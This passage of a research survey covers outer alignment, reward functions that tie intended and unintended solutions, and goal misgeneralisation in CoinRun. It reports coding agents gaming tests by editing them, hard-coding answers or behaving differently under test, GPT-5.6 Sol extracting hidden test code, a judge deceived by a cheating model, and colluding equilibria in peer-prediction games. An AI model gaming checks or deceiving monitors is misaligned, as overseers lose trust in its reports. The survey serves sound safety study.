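A later discussion restated outer alignment for reinforcement learning more simply, as the condition that some aligned policy gets a higher average reward on the training distribution than any unaligned policy. This rules out unaligned optima, even though it mentions only one aligned policy. If an aligned policy earns 10 and every unaligned policy earns less, no unaligned policy can be optimal. The condition is weaker than requiring every optimum to be aligned only if "higher" means "at least as high", because an unaligned policy could then tie for the highest reward.

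| Best scores | Every optimum is aligned | An aligned policy earns more than any unaligned one | An aligned policy earns at least as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned 10, unaligned 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aligned 10, unaligned 10 | No | No | Yes |
| Aligned 9, unaligned 10 | No | No | No |
| Both approach 10 but never reach it | Yes, as there is no optimum | No | No |

The last column corresponds to partial implementation when an optimum exists. On a strict reading, the new wording is as demanding as Hubinger's in the first three rows and avoids the loophole in his wording in the fourth.

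The reference to the training distribution makes a larger difference. In the earlier example, the robot meets no fire in training, so a policy that would leave the building in a fire scores the same as one that would block the exit, and the strict wording fails. Hubinger's version breaks the tie if a fire ever occurs after deployment and the reward penalises blocking the exit.

### What counts as optimal prediction

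The choice of data also affects which kinds of prediction qualify. An ideal predictor might consider every computer program that fits the data so far and give more weight to shorter ones (a universal prior). Some researchers worry that these programs would include simulations of intelligent beings who predict accurately for a while and then distort their predictions to gain power. Hubinger's overview treated this as an outer alignment problem for some prediction-based proposals, such as a system that works only on scientific and technical questions.

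*Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* disagrees. Imitating a person amounts to predicting what she would do and then doing it, so if prediction is unsafe at the optimum, imitation is too. But under Hubinger's footnote, an optimal predictor has the lowest possible loss on everything it encounters. A program that distorts an answer to gain power makes that answer less accurate, so it isn't optimal. A malicious program could still predict perfectly until deployment, so nobody can tell in advance whether a model is optimal. The post treats this danger as an inner alignment problem.

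The argument is weaker when a prediction can change what happens. A model that forecasts world events might get its lowest loss by making forecasts that lead people to act more predictably. Whether this counts as optimal depends on how optimal performance is defined. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and even the best predictor has a loss of 0.3 on a hard question and 0 on an easy one. If deliberately giving one wrong answer brings ten easy questions instead of ten hard ones, it adds 1 to the total loss and avoids 3. The wrong answer is optimal if the model minimises its total loss over time, but not if it must have the lowest loss on each question it receives.

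In the discussion, the post's author preferred the second standard, because ordinary supervised training penalises the wrong answer every time and doesn't give the model credit for the easier questions. Another researcher replied that the opposite could happen if developers also tune the training settings according to results over many questions. He also doubted that the concept was useful for a system that can only label images. If no possible label is dangerous, the system is safe whatever loss its developers use, even one that rewards it for calling dogs cats.

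For a language model, even the right answer may be unclear, because most prompts that users could type never appeared in the training text and so have no true continuation to compare with the model's. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* suggests several ways to define one. A designer could extend the training text with a universal prior, or extend it the way people would if they became very good at predicting it. The most elaborate option is to take all the ways quantum events could have turned out since some point in the past, keep the worlds in which researchers trained the same model on the same text, and average over the further text in those worlds. Different options can produce different optima, so whether all optimal models are aligned may depend on which option the designer chooses.

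### Whether the set of optima matters

Turner calls the search for a loss function that is safe to optimise perfectly a "red herring". He argues that a loss function shapes a model as a chisel shapes a statue, and doesn't have to resemble the result. In training, each score slightly changes the network, strengthening whatever computations produced good results. A behaviour that never occurs in training gets no reinforcement, even if it would have earned the highest score.

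Dog training works in a similar way. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't want a dog that lifts its paws as often as possible, although that would earn the most treats. The treat is useful because of what the dog learns next. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, whom Turner quotes, likewise thinks designers should worry less about the extreme optima of their objectives, since an objective affects a system through the samples that shape it during training.

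Turner describes an AI that learns to find gold coins in mazes while a person watches through a window and presses a reward button. The AI could earn the same reward by replacing the window with a screen that shows a false video, so the reward function has an unintended optimum. But an AI that training has led to want gold coins has no reason to build the screen. In a dialogue that Turner wrote, and that Hubinger called a reasonable representation of his own views, the Hubinger character accepts this in principle. But he says that in practice the designer would need more reward data to rule out an AI that wants, for example, silver coins, and should still worry about ways to get the button pressed through deception.

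*Misaligned by Design* (2025) gives some support to the idea that an objective that correctly represents human goals may not be the best one for training. It studies models trained with a loss that weights each kind of error by how much it matters to people. These weights don't distort what a model should aim for, but they can weaken its incentive to learn.

On the chisel view, Hubinger's condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe model. Training may find an aligned model even though some optima are unaligned, or stop at an unaligned model even though every optimum is aligned. But a designer who relies on the chisel view has to predict which model training will find. Turner concedes that researchers are unlikely to get a precise theory of this in time, and says that he would become more pessimistic if the approach hadn't led to verified insights within about a year. He also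 accepts that rewarding a chess program only for winning works well, because the rules define winning exactly.

Hubinger later moved away from a condition on all optima and proposed that developers should describe the model they hope to get and explain why training would produce it. *A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories* (2022) summarises this framework, in which outer alignment means only that a model that optimises the loss would be desirable. Turner quotes Hubinger as saying that the biggest mistake in the original terms was to presume that developers should find an aligned loss function and then a model that optimises it. The newer approach is closer to partial implementation, since developers pick out one good solution and rely on training to reach it.

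More recent papers differ in how they use the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment". *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* returns to the 2019 definitions. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) locates the problem in any mismatch between what designers want and the measure they train on, and proposes treating that mismatch as a generalisation problem. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which Hubinger adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, outer alignment is the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that models don't generalise in misaligned ways. Neither description mentions optima. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* also reports that Hubinger considers overseeing smarter systems the crucial problem. He thinks it is hard because people couldn't reliably tell whether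 such a system's behaviour was good. They therefore couldn't tell whether an optimal model was aligned either.

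## Training rewards that intended and unintended solutions both maximise

In video games and programming exercises, people can usually tell whether a trained system has done what they wanted. Researchers can therefore use these tasks to check how often an unintended solution scores as well as the intended one, and which of the two the system learns.

### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to measure how well trained agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The only reward is for collecting the coin, and a level ends when the character collects it or dies, or after 1,000 steps. An agent that just runs to the right therefore earns as much as one that looks for the coin.

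Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moved the coin to find out which of these policies training produces. They trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always beside the end wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward function was not at fault, since running past the coin scored badly in the new levels, but the two policies had scored the same on every training level.

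Counting coins can hide the problem, because an agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels where the coin had been moved. A baseline agent that ignored the coin got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. When the trained agent missed the coin, it went past and kept moving to the right.

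The agent might have been heading for the end wall rather than simply running right, since both shortcuts fit the training levels. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the agent could walk through. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. However, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so it had learned a different shortcut from the part of the system that chooses actions.

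*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a similar result for a language model. In the biased training questions, the right answer was always option A, so choosing A earned the same reward as working out the answer. The model learned to choose by position, and it could select A even when its written reasoning supported the correct answer under another letter.

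### How many levels have to be different

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on a mix of levels, some with the coin in a fixed place and others with it placed randomly. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it in the test levels, and raising that share made them more likely still.

This improvement came from a very small difference in reward. Suppose an agent that ignores the coin still gets it in 55.5% of the levels where the coin has moved, as the baseline agent did in the rerun. If the coin moves in 2% of levels, the agent misses it in 0.02 × 0.445, or about 0.9%, of all levels. An equally skilful agent that looks for the coin therefore earns less than 1% more.

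The training levels don't have to include every coin position either. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level also learned to find coins in the rest of it.

A small margin doesn't always work so well. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the mouse learned to go there. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere within increasingly large areas around the corner. The mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large. Always going to the corner no longer earned the highest score, so this failure resembles the sorting example, in which training stops at a memorised table although a better program exists.

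### Tests that reject correct programs

Developers also train language models to write code by rewarding programs that pass a set of tests. Most of the public evidence on how models game such tests comes from benchmarks, which score models without training them. A benchmark can show which solutions would earn the highest reward if a developer trained on its tests, and how existing models behave on those tests, but not what further training on them would produce.

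The intended solution may not even be among the highest-scoring ones. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software problems from open-source projects. A model sees a description of the problem and the existing code, but not the tests, and its solution must pass all of them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

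In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one set of tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so correct programs that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for. In one case, the tests covered three bugs, but the description covered only one. OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed, so flaws are probably less common in the rest of the benchmark, but the 82 flawed problems in the audit alone make up 16% of the whole benchmark.

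A model can pass such tests if it remembers the original solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible to solve from their descriptions alone. In one, the model's reasoning mentioned an unstated requirement that it knew from the software's release notes. All the frontier models OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. A model that supplies a remembered name may be acting in good faith, but a reward based on these tests would favour memory over skill.

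OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI has since audited it too and found serious problems in about 30% of its 731 public tasks.

Faulty tests also seem to encourage deliberate gaming. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested three coding agents on 154 hard programming problems and let them read and edit the test files. For nine problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem's rules. The table counts the problems on which an agent hard-coded expected answers instead of relying on a general solution.

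| Coding agent | Other problems | Problems with faulty tests |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 1 of 145 | 4 of 9 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 of 145 | 3 of 9 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 145 | 2 of 9 |

Nine problems are too few to estimate the rates precisely, but the difference is large for all three agents. For some of these problems, the expected answer was an arbitrary choice among valid ones, so a legitimate solution could pass only by luck.

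### Tasks that only gaming can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created such conflicts on purpose in *ImpossibleBench*. They had a language model alter the tests for problems from two existing benchmarks so that the tests contradicted the written task. In the "one-off" version, a single test requires a wrong answer, such as 5 where the task implies 4. In the "conflicting" version, one test requires 4 and another requires 5 for the same input. For the larger software problems, from SWE-bench Verified, they checked that the original human solution failed the altered tests.

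The main instructions were to follow the written task, stop and explain if the tests were wrong, and not modify the tests. A model can pass only by violating the task, so the ideal pass rate is 0%. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off software problems. The table gives results for the conflicting version, first with the standard set-up and then with an added option to end the task by flagging it for a human.

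| Model | Standard set-up | With an option to flag the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | A much smaller reduction than for the other two |
| o3 | 49% | 12% |

Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, while OpenAI's newer models improved less over its older ones. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly cheated by editing the tests, whereas GPT-5 and o3 more often wrote programs that behaved differently when being tested.

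Models were more likely to cheat on the impossible version of a problem if the original version was easy, so the difficulty of the underlying problems was not the main reason they cheated. Letting models submit several times and see which tests they had failed raised the average pass rate on the original software problems from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the cheating rate on the conflicting version from 33% to 38%.

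The wording of the instructions had a much larger effect on short, self-contained problems than on larger software problems. On the short conflicting problems, GPT-5 cheated on 1% and o3 on 33% with the strictest instructions, but both cheated on more than 85% with looser ones. One of the looser versions told models to pass all the tests, so a model that did so was obeying part of its instructions. But the rates were still above 85% when another version asked only for a program that followed the written task. On the larger software problems, looser wording raised GPT-5's rate only from 54% to 66%.

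These tasks are designed so that the highest-scoring policy is unacceptable. For example, a faulty test may score a memorised table higher than a program that actually sorts. Letting the model flag a task is effective because it gives the model an honest way to finish. A developer who used the same tests as a reward would also have to reward flagging, or training would discourage it. A fixed reward for flagging would then let the model earn reward by flagging hard but possible tasks instead of solving them, unless the developer checked whether the flags were justified.

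### When special cases tie with honest programs

Even sound tests can give the same score to an honest program and one that recognises the tested cases and returns the expected answers, but such ties were rare in *EvilGenie*. On the 145 problems without known flaws in their tests, the three agents hard-coded expected answers in only four of 435 attempts. Claude sometimes hard-coded answers for only a few tests and still failed others it could see.

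Claude more often used heuristics, which work for many inputs but don't solve the general problem. For example, a program might handle small inputs correctly and return 0 for all large ones because 0 is usually right. Gabor and colleagues found heuristics in Claude's solutions to 30 of the 145 problems, in one of Codex's and in none of Gemini's. They consider heuristics undesirable but don't count them as clear reward hacking, since a heuristic may be a model's best effort on a problem it can't solve. Only six of Claude's 30 heuristic solutions passed every visible test, so most scored lower than a correct program would.

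Whether to count programs that fail the visible tests depends on the purpose of the study. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measures cheating only among programs that pass them, because a program that fails has not obtained the reward. This is the right measure for a developer who wants to know what training would reinforce. Gabor and colleagues warn that it misses failed attempts to cheat, which matter to someone who wants to know what a model is inclined to do.

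### One model, with cheating counted three ways

The testing organisation METR (2026) had the same difficulty in June when it tried to measure what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans when the model completes it half the time. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

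| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range its tasks can measure reliably |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the first figure is close to Claude Opus 4.6's result, and the last amounts to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measure of the model's capabilities. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

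Each row can be read as a different reward function for the same behaviour. If cheating counts as success, training on these tasks rewards it as much as honest work. Under METR's usual rule, detected cheating scores lower than an honest solution, but undetected cheating still scores just as high.

It isn't clear whether cheating becomes more common as models improve. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more, with Claude as an exception. Gabor and colleagues compared models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found no significant overall trend over time, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that newer models solve more of the benchmark's problems honestly, so cheating may have moved to harder tasks.

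### What breaks a tie

To break a tie between two policies, a designer needs a situation where they behave differently and a reward that is correct there. The situation can be a level with the coin in the middle for CoinRun, or a new list for a sorting program.

Maskin's mechanism relies on a similar difference, a reversal in a whistle-blower's ranking that lets her profit from exposing a false agreement. She already knows about the reversal, so the authority doesn't have to discover it. But a single learner that uses a shortcut gains nothing by revealing where it fails, so the designer has to find a case where it fails and know the right answer for that case.

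Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, analyse what happens when few training levels distinguish a true goal, such as finding the cheese, from a proxy goal, such as going to the corner. Scores on the true goal run from 0 to 1. In a distinguishing level, a policy can pursue the proxy perfectly and score more than C below the best possible. In every other level, the best ways to pursue the proxy are also best for the true goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment, and suppose training stops within ε of the highest average score. The researchers prove that if α ≤ ε, training may produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and scores, on average, more than βC below the best possible.

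Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels and 90% of levels after deployment, and a mouse that goes to the corner in one of these levels loses slightly more than 0.8 in reward. If training can stop 0.02 below the optimum, it may produce a mouse that always goes to the corner, because that mouse loses only about 0.008 on average during training. After deployment, it loses more than 0.72 on average. The theorem doesn't establish that training will produce such a mouse. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of training levels helped a great deal, although it created only a tiny gap in average training reward between the intended and unintended behaviour.

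Their remedy is to choose training levels according to the agent's regret,

regret(π, level) = best possible score in the level − score of π in the level.

An adversary looks for the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent is trained to minimise that highest regret. If the mouse always goes to the corner, the adversary keeps choosing mazes with cheese elsewhere, and the average loss rises from 0.008 to over 0.8. The adversary thus plays part of the whistle-blower's role. If the agent can see the whole level, an ideal policy has zero regret on every level, so any policy whose highest regret is within ε of that ideal scores within ε of the optimum on every mixture of those levels, including the mixture it meets after deployment.

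In experiments with small grid worlds, existing regret-based training methods were more robust than standard training, but they sometimes still produced agents that pursued the proxy. The proof also assumes that the designer can train in levels where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behaviour, and has a correct reward for those levels. If every available level puts the cheese in the corner, the adversary cannot select one that distinguishes the two goals.

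### Hidden tests and their limits

A test can expose a program that special-cases known tests if the program's author hasn't seen that test. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests from models reduced cheating to nearly zero. It also lowered their scores on the original, solvable problems, probably in part because models could no longer use the tests to check their work or learn about requirements missing from the description. Zhong and colleagues therefore also let models read the tests but not change them. This restored scores on the original problems and greatly reduced cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests, but it didn't stop models from writing programs that special-cased the tests.

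*EvilGenie* held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. On problems without known flaws in their tests, no program with hard-coded answers passed both the visible and the hidden tests. But three of Claude's heuristic solutions did, because the tests didn't cover the cases where they failed. Across all three agents, four honest programs passed the visible tests but each failed one hidden test. *Countdown-Code* likewise notes that failing hidden tests does not prove that a program cheated.

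The number of hidden tests matters as well as what they cover. Suppose a heuristic gives the right answer for 95% of inputs, and the designer chooses hidden tests at random from the same inputs. The heuristic passes all of 10 tests with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and all of 100 tests with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But if the hidden tests use only small inputs, and the heuristic fails only on large ones, adding more of these tests won't expose it.

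Hidden tests also make errors in a task description more harmful. SWE-bench Verified hides its tests, so a model can't learn by reading them that they require a particular function name. A designer who hides tests to prevent a tie between intended and unintended solutions may therefore create a reward that no honest solution can reliably maximise. The tests also have to stay hidden. In one of METR's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

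Another way to distinguish two programs with the same test results is to inspect how they work. Gabor and colleagues asked language models to judge whether each program was an honest attempt. On problems without known flaws, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one honest program and, as far as they could tell, missed no cheating. Adding hidden tests helped only minimally. However, their collection had only 12 confirmed cases of misbehaviour. On a much larger collection, Zhong and colleagues found that Claude models detected 86–89% of cheating on short problems but only 42–65% on larger software problems. In one case, the judge accepted the cheating model's claim that its change preserved compatibility with older code.

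If a developer makes such a judge part of the reward, a program that deceives the judge again earns the same reward as an honest one. METR has a related concern about monitoring. It could be more worried if future models visibly misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

### Which of the equal solutions training finds

When a tie remains, the result depends on how the system learns, so Turner asks designers to study the training process instead of the set of optima. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn shortcuts that are easier to recognise than the intended goal or that provide more frequent reward. In one of their games, an agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest required a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests,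 it still went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use.

They also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. When the red line didn't block the way, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had mostly learned to follow colour. Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices on a larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. The two studies used different objects and training set-ups, so neither preference seems to hold for all agents.

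In Brown and Young's basic experiment, each training maze contained one object, such as a red cross. An agent could earn the same reward by pursuing red things, crosses or any object at all. Brown and Young trained 108 agents, each on one object or on two in succession, and gave each agent 276 different pairs of objects to choose between.

The choices were surprisingly consistent, although training had never required the agents to compare objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the probability of choosing object A over object B was

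1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B))).

If A scores 2 points more than B, for example, the agent should choose A about 88% of the time. For about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores, this model correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often.

Earlier training also affected later choices. If an agent learned to pursue red crosses and then black crosses, it valued crosses more than if it had trained only on black crosses. But it learned to value black much less than if the two objects had not shared a shape. Changing the order of the two stages could significantly change the agent's final preferences, even though the tasks and rewards were the same.

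Brown and Young predicted many of these effects with a simple model that represents an agent's preferences as a few numbers and simulates how training would change them to increase reward. Its predictions remained accurate for kinds of training sequence that Brown and Young had not used to fit it. But the agents were small networks in simple mazes, and a language model's possible goals are much harder to list than a few colours and shapes.

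A more general hypothesis is that training favours simple solutions. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites evidence that neural networks fit simpler patterns first. It explains that some developers find this encouraging because, if human feedback is nearly correct, the simplest rule that fits it may be to do what people intended. A rule that also exploits the raters' mistakes is more complex because it has to include those mistakes.

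The sorting program illustrates when this might work. A table of ten stored answers can be shorter than a sorting routine, but a table of 10,000 answers is much longer, while the routine stays the same length. Adding visible tests may therefore favour the routine, even though both programs still pass every test. This is only an analogy, because a solution that is simple for a neural network need not be a short program.

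In CoinRun, simplicity seems to favour the wrong solution, since an agent can run right without recognising the coin. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes that earlier researchers suggested a bias towards simplicity as the main cause of goal misgeneralisation. It also raises the theoretical possibility that, because gaining resources or control is useful for many tasks, a network might represent that pattern more simply than a separate policy for each task. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) argues, also on theoretical grounds, that standard methods for training language models on problems with checkable answers have their own simplicity bias.

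Designers can influence which solution is simplest for a network. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) changes a network's activation functions, the small calculations each unit performs, to suit particular datasets. Its cases include tasks where shortcuts are a known problem, in which the usual bias towards simple solutions may do harm. Earlier training can also influence the result. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes experiments from 2023 in which a strong model learned from a weaker model's imperfect answers. The strong model recovered the true answers more reliably if it had first trained on related material without labels. The weaker model's errors were the same in both cases, but they may have been harder to fit for a model already trained on the subject.

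## Games between AI models with more than one equilibrium

To expose a model's shortcuts, a designer can train other models alongside it and make each one's reward depend on what the others do. This creates a game between the models, which may have equilibria the designer doesn't want. Economists study the same problem with workers, but raising a model's reward, unlike raising a wage, doesn't cost money.

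### Paying two models to agree

Suppose a designer wants two models to answer yes-or-no questions that she can't answer herself. "Yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right. Each model sees the right answer 80% of the time and the wrong one otherwise, and their errors are independent. She gives each model a reward of 1 whenever their answers match.

Honest models match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model that sees "yes" therefore expects an honest partner to answer "yes" 68% of the time, so answering "no" would lower its expected reward. This makes honesty an equilibrium. Always answering "yes" is also an equilibrium, and it gives both models a higher reward because they match 100% of the time, just as Demski and Sappington's managers both did better by always producing little.

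The designer can correct for this by subtracting the rate of matches that would occur anyway. She estimates that rate by measuring how often one model's answer to a question matches the other model's answer to an unrelated question.

| What the models do | Matches on the same question | Matches across questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Both always answer "yes" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
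| Both invert every answer | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| One is honest, one inverts | 32% | 50% | −0.18 |

A formula for each model's score gives all the equilibria. Let d be the probability that a model answers "yes" after seeing "yes", minus the probability that it answers "yes" after seeing "no". An honest model has d = 1, a model that reports the opposite of what it sees has d = −1, and a model that ignores what it sees has d = 0. Each model's score is 0.18 × d₁ × d₂. If d₂ is positive, the first model scores highest with d₁ = 1, and if d₂ is negative, it scores highest with d₁ = −1. If d₂ is zero, the first model scores zero whatever it does.

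Always answering "yes" is therefore still an equilibrium, but only a weak one, and it yields a lower reward than honesty. The inverted equilibrium is more troublesome because it is strict, yields the same reward as honesty, and gives the designer wrong answers 80% of the time.

No other formula based only on the models' answers could remove the inverted equilibrium in this example. Swapping "yes" and "no" leaves the probability of every combination of observations unchanged, so two models that both act as if they had seen the opposite face the same incentives as two honest ones. If "yes" were right 70% of the time, the swap would be detectable, because honest models would answer "yes" to 62% of the questions and inverting models to only 38%.

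Checking a few answers also breaks the symmetry. Suppose the designer can verify 1% of the questions, the models can't tell which, and she replaces the peer score on those questions with a reward R for a right answer. In the inverted equilibrium, a model that switches to honesty loses 0.36 on each unchecked question and gains an average of 0.6R on each checked one. It gains overall if R is greater than 0.36 × 0.99 / (0.6 × 0.01) = 59.4. A smaller reward would give the honest equilibrium a higher average score than the inverted one, but both would still be equilibria. With a reward of 60, honesty is the best strategy whatever the other model does. The designer can set the reward this high because it is only a number, but the method fails if the models learn to recognise the questions she checks.

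Models could also coordinate on an irrelevant feature of the question that both can see. If they answer "yes" exactly when a question has an even number of words, and half the questions do, they always match on the same question and match half the time across questions. Their score is 0.5, well above the 0.18 they get for answering honestly.

### Peer prediction for language models

Schemes that score a report by how it relates to other people's reports are known as peer prediction. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the idea to language models that write long answers. They score one model, the source, by how much its answer helps an expert model predict the answer of another, the target. The expert may be much weaker than either. The source's score is

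log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer),

where both probabilities come from the expert. In the yes-or-no example, an expert who expects honesty gives the target's answer a 50% chance beforehand. Once it sees the source's answer, it gives the matching answer a 68% chance. An honest source earns 0.68 × ln(0.68/0.5) + 0.32 × ln(0.32/0.5), or about 0.07 on average, while a source that alone inverts its answers earns about −0.21. If both models always answer "yes", the expert can predict this without help, so the source earns nothing. The expert also reads the question, so it could predict answers based on the number of words too, provided it recognised the pattern.

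Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all the models share the same beliefs about how their answers are related, and that no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher score, though others can tie with it. The proof relies on the fact that a report computed from a model's own answer can't carry more information about the others' answers than the answer itself. A code that swaps "yes" and "no" carries just as much, so if all the models use it and the expert has adapted to it, they score as well as honest models. The expert in the experiments could in principle learn such a code, because its prompt included the source's and the target's answers to three earlier questions.

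A further theorem shows that when models hold different beliefs, honesty is an approximate equilibrium if the group is large and varied enough. The number required depends on bounds on how strongly the answers can be related and how far the beliefs can differ. With four possible answers and bounds that add up to 5, the formula gives about 720 participants and 720 experts for 95% confidence that no one gains more than 0.5 by lying.

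The main training experiment used four participants, all copies of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and one expert with only 135 million. One participant was told to deceive. The questions covered 85 subjects. The researchers first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer score. The model recovered most of the lost accuracy without being given the correct answers. Training on peer scores also worked better than training on ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge model.

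This is evidence that peer scores can identify truthful answers, but it does not test which equilibrium models would reach. Three of the four participants were honest, and the training pairs came from a fixed collection of answers, whereas in a game every model would keep adjusting to the others.

Another experiment comes closer to the question by varying how many of the four participants deceived. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceivers scored higher than honest participants when they made up at least half the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants scored higher, except that results were mixed when three of the four deceived. An equilibrium, however, depends on whether a participant would have scored higher by switching. Qiu and colleagues tested this with the smaller expert and found that honesty was better overall, even in a mostly deceptive group.

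But these deceivers were told to write convincing falsehoods, not to agree on a common code. Uncoordinated falsehoods are less useful for predicting one another on open questions, which have many wrong answers, than on yes-or-no questions, which have only one. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover deception by one participant at a time, not collusion.

They also found, to their surprise, that peer prediction often worked better with a weaker expert. Judge models did worse than random guessing when they rated deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, whereas peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. They argue that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone and has to rely on the source, so a misleading source does more damage to the expert's predictions and is penalized more.

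The pattern varied with the size of the expert model and the subject. When two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered, one honestly and one deceptively, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert but on only 44% with a 3-billion-parameter one. The correlation between peer scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A designer would have to check the method against known answers in each field before trusting it there.

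### Making the verifier commit first

Peer scoring treats the participants alike, but a designer may have a weak model that she trusts and a stronger one that she does not. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a game between two such models. The weak model, the verifier, earns a reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The stronger model, the prover, sends the verifier a message and earns a reward when the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is correct.

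In one of their tasks, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover sends coordinates, and the verifier looks there. This protocol is complete because a helpful prover can always convince the verifier when there is a plus sign. It is also sound because no prover can convince the verifier when there isn't one.

Whether the game leads to such a protocol depends on which model commits to a strategy first and on when the models receive the particular case. Anil and colleagues compared all eight possible orders.

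| Order of play | Are all equilibria complete and sound? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier commits before the prover does and before seeing the case (two versions) | Yes | Nothing |
| Both commit at the same time, then see the case | No | The verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover commits, then the verifier, then both see the case | No | The prover reveals nothing |
| Verifier sees the case before committing (four versions) | No | The verifier adopts a fixed answer that happens to suit this case |

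When the prover and verifier commit at the same time, using the coordinates is an equilibrium, but ignoring them can be one too. The prover gains nothing by sending accurate coordinates if the verifier ignores them, and the verifier gains nothing by reading them if the prover always sends the same ones, so neither can start a useful protocol alone. This is again only partial implementation, because the game can also have an uninformative equilibrium, like the one in which both models always answer "yes".

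If the prover commits first, it does best to reveal nothing. The prover's loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". If half the images contain a plus sign, a prover that reveals nothing leaves the verifier at p = 0.5, for a loss of about 0.69. If its messages instead moved p to 0.9 for half the images and to 0.1 for the rest, its average loss would be about 1.20, because lowering p to 0.1 adds more to the loss than raising p to 0.9 removes.

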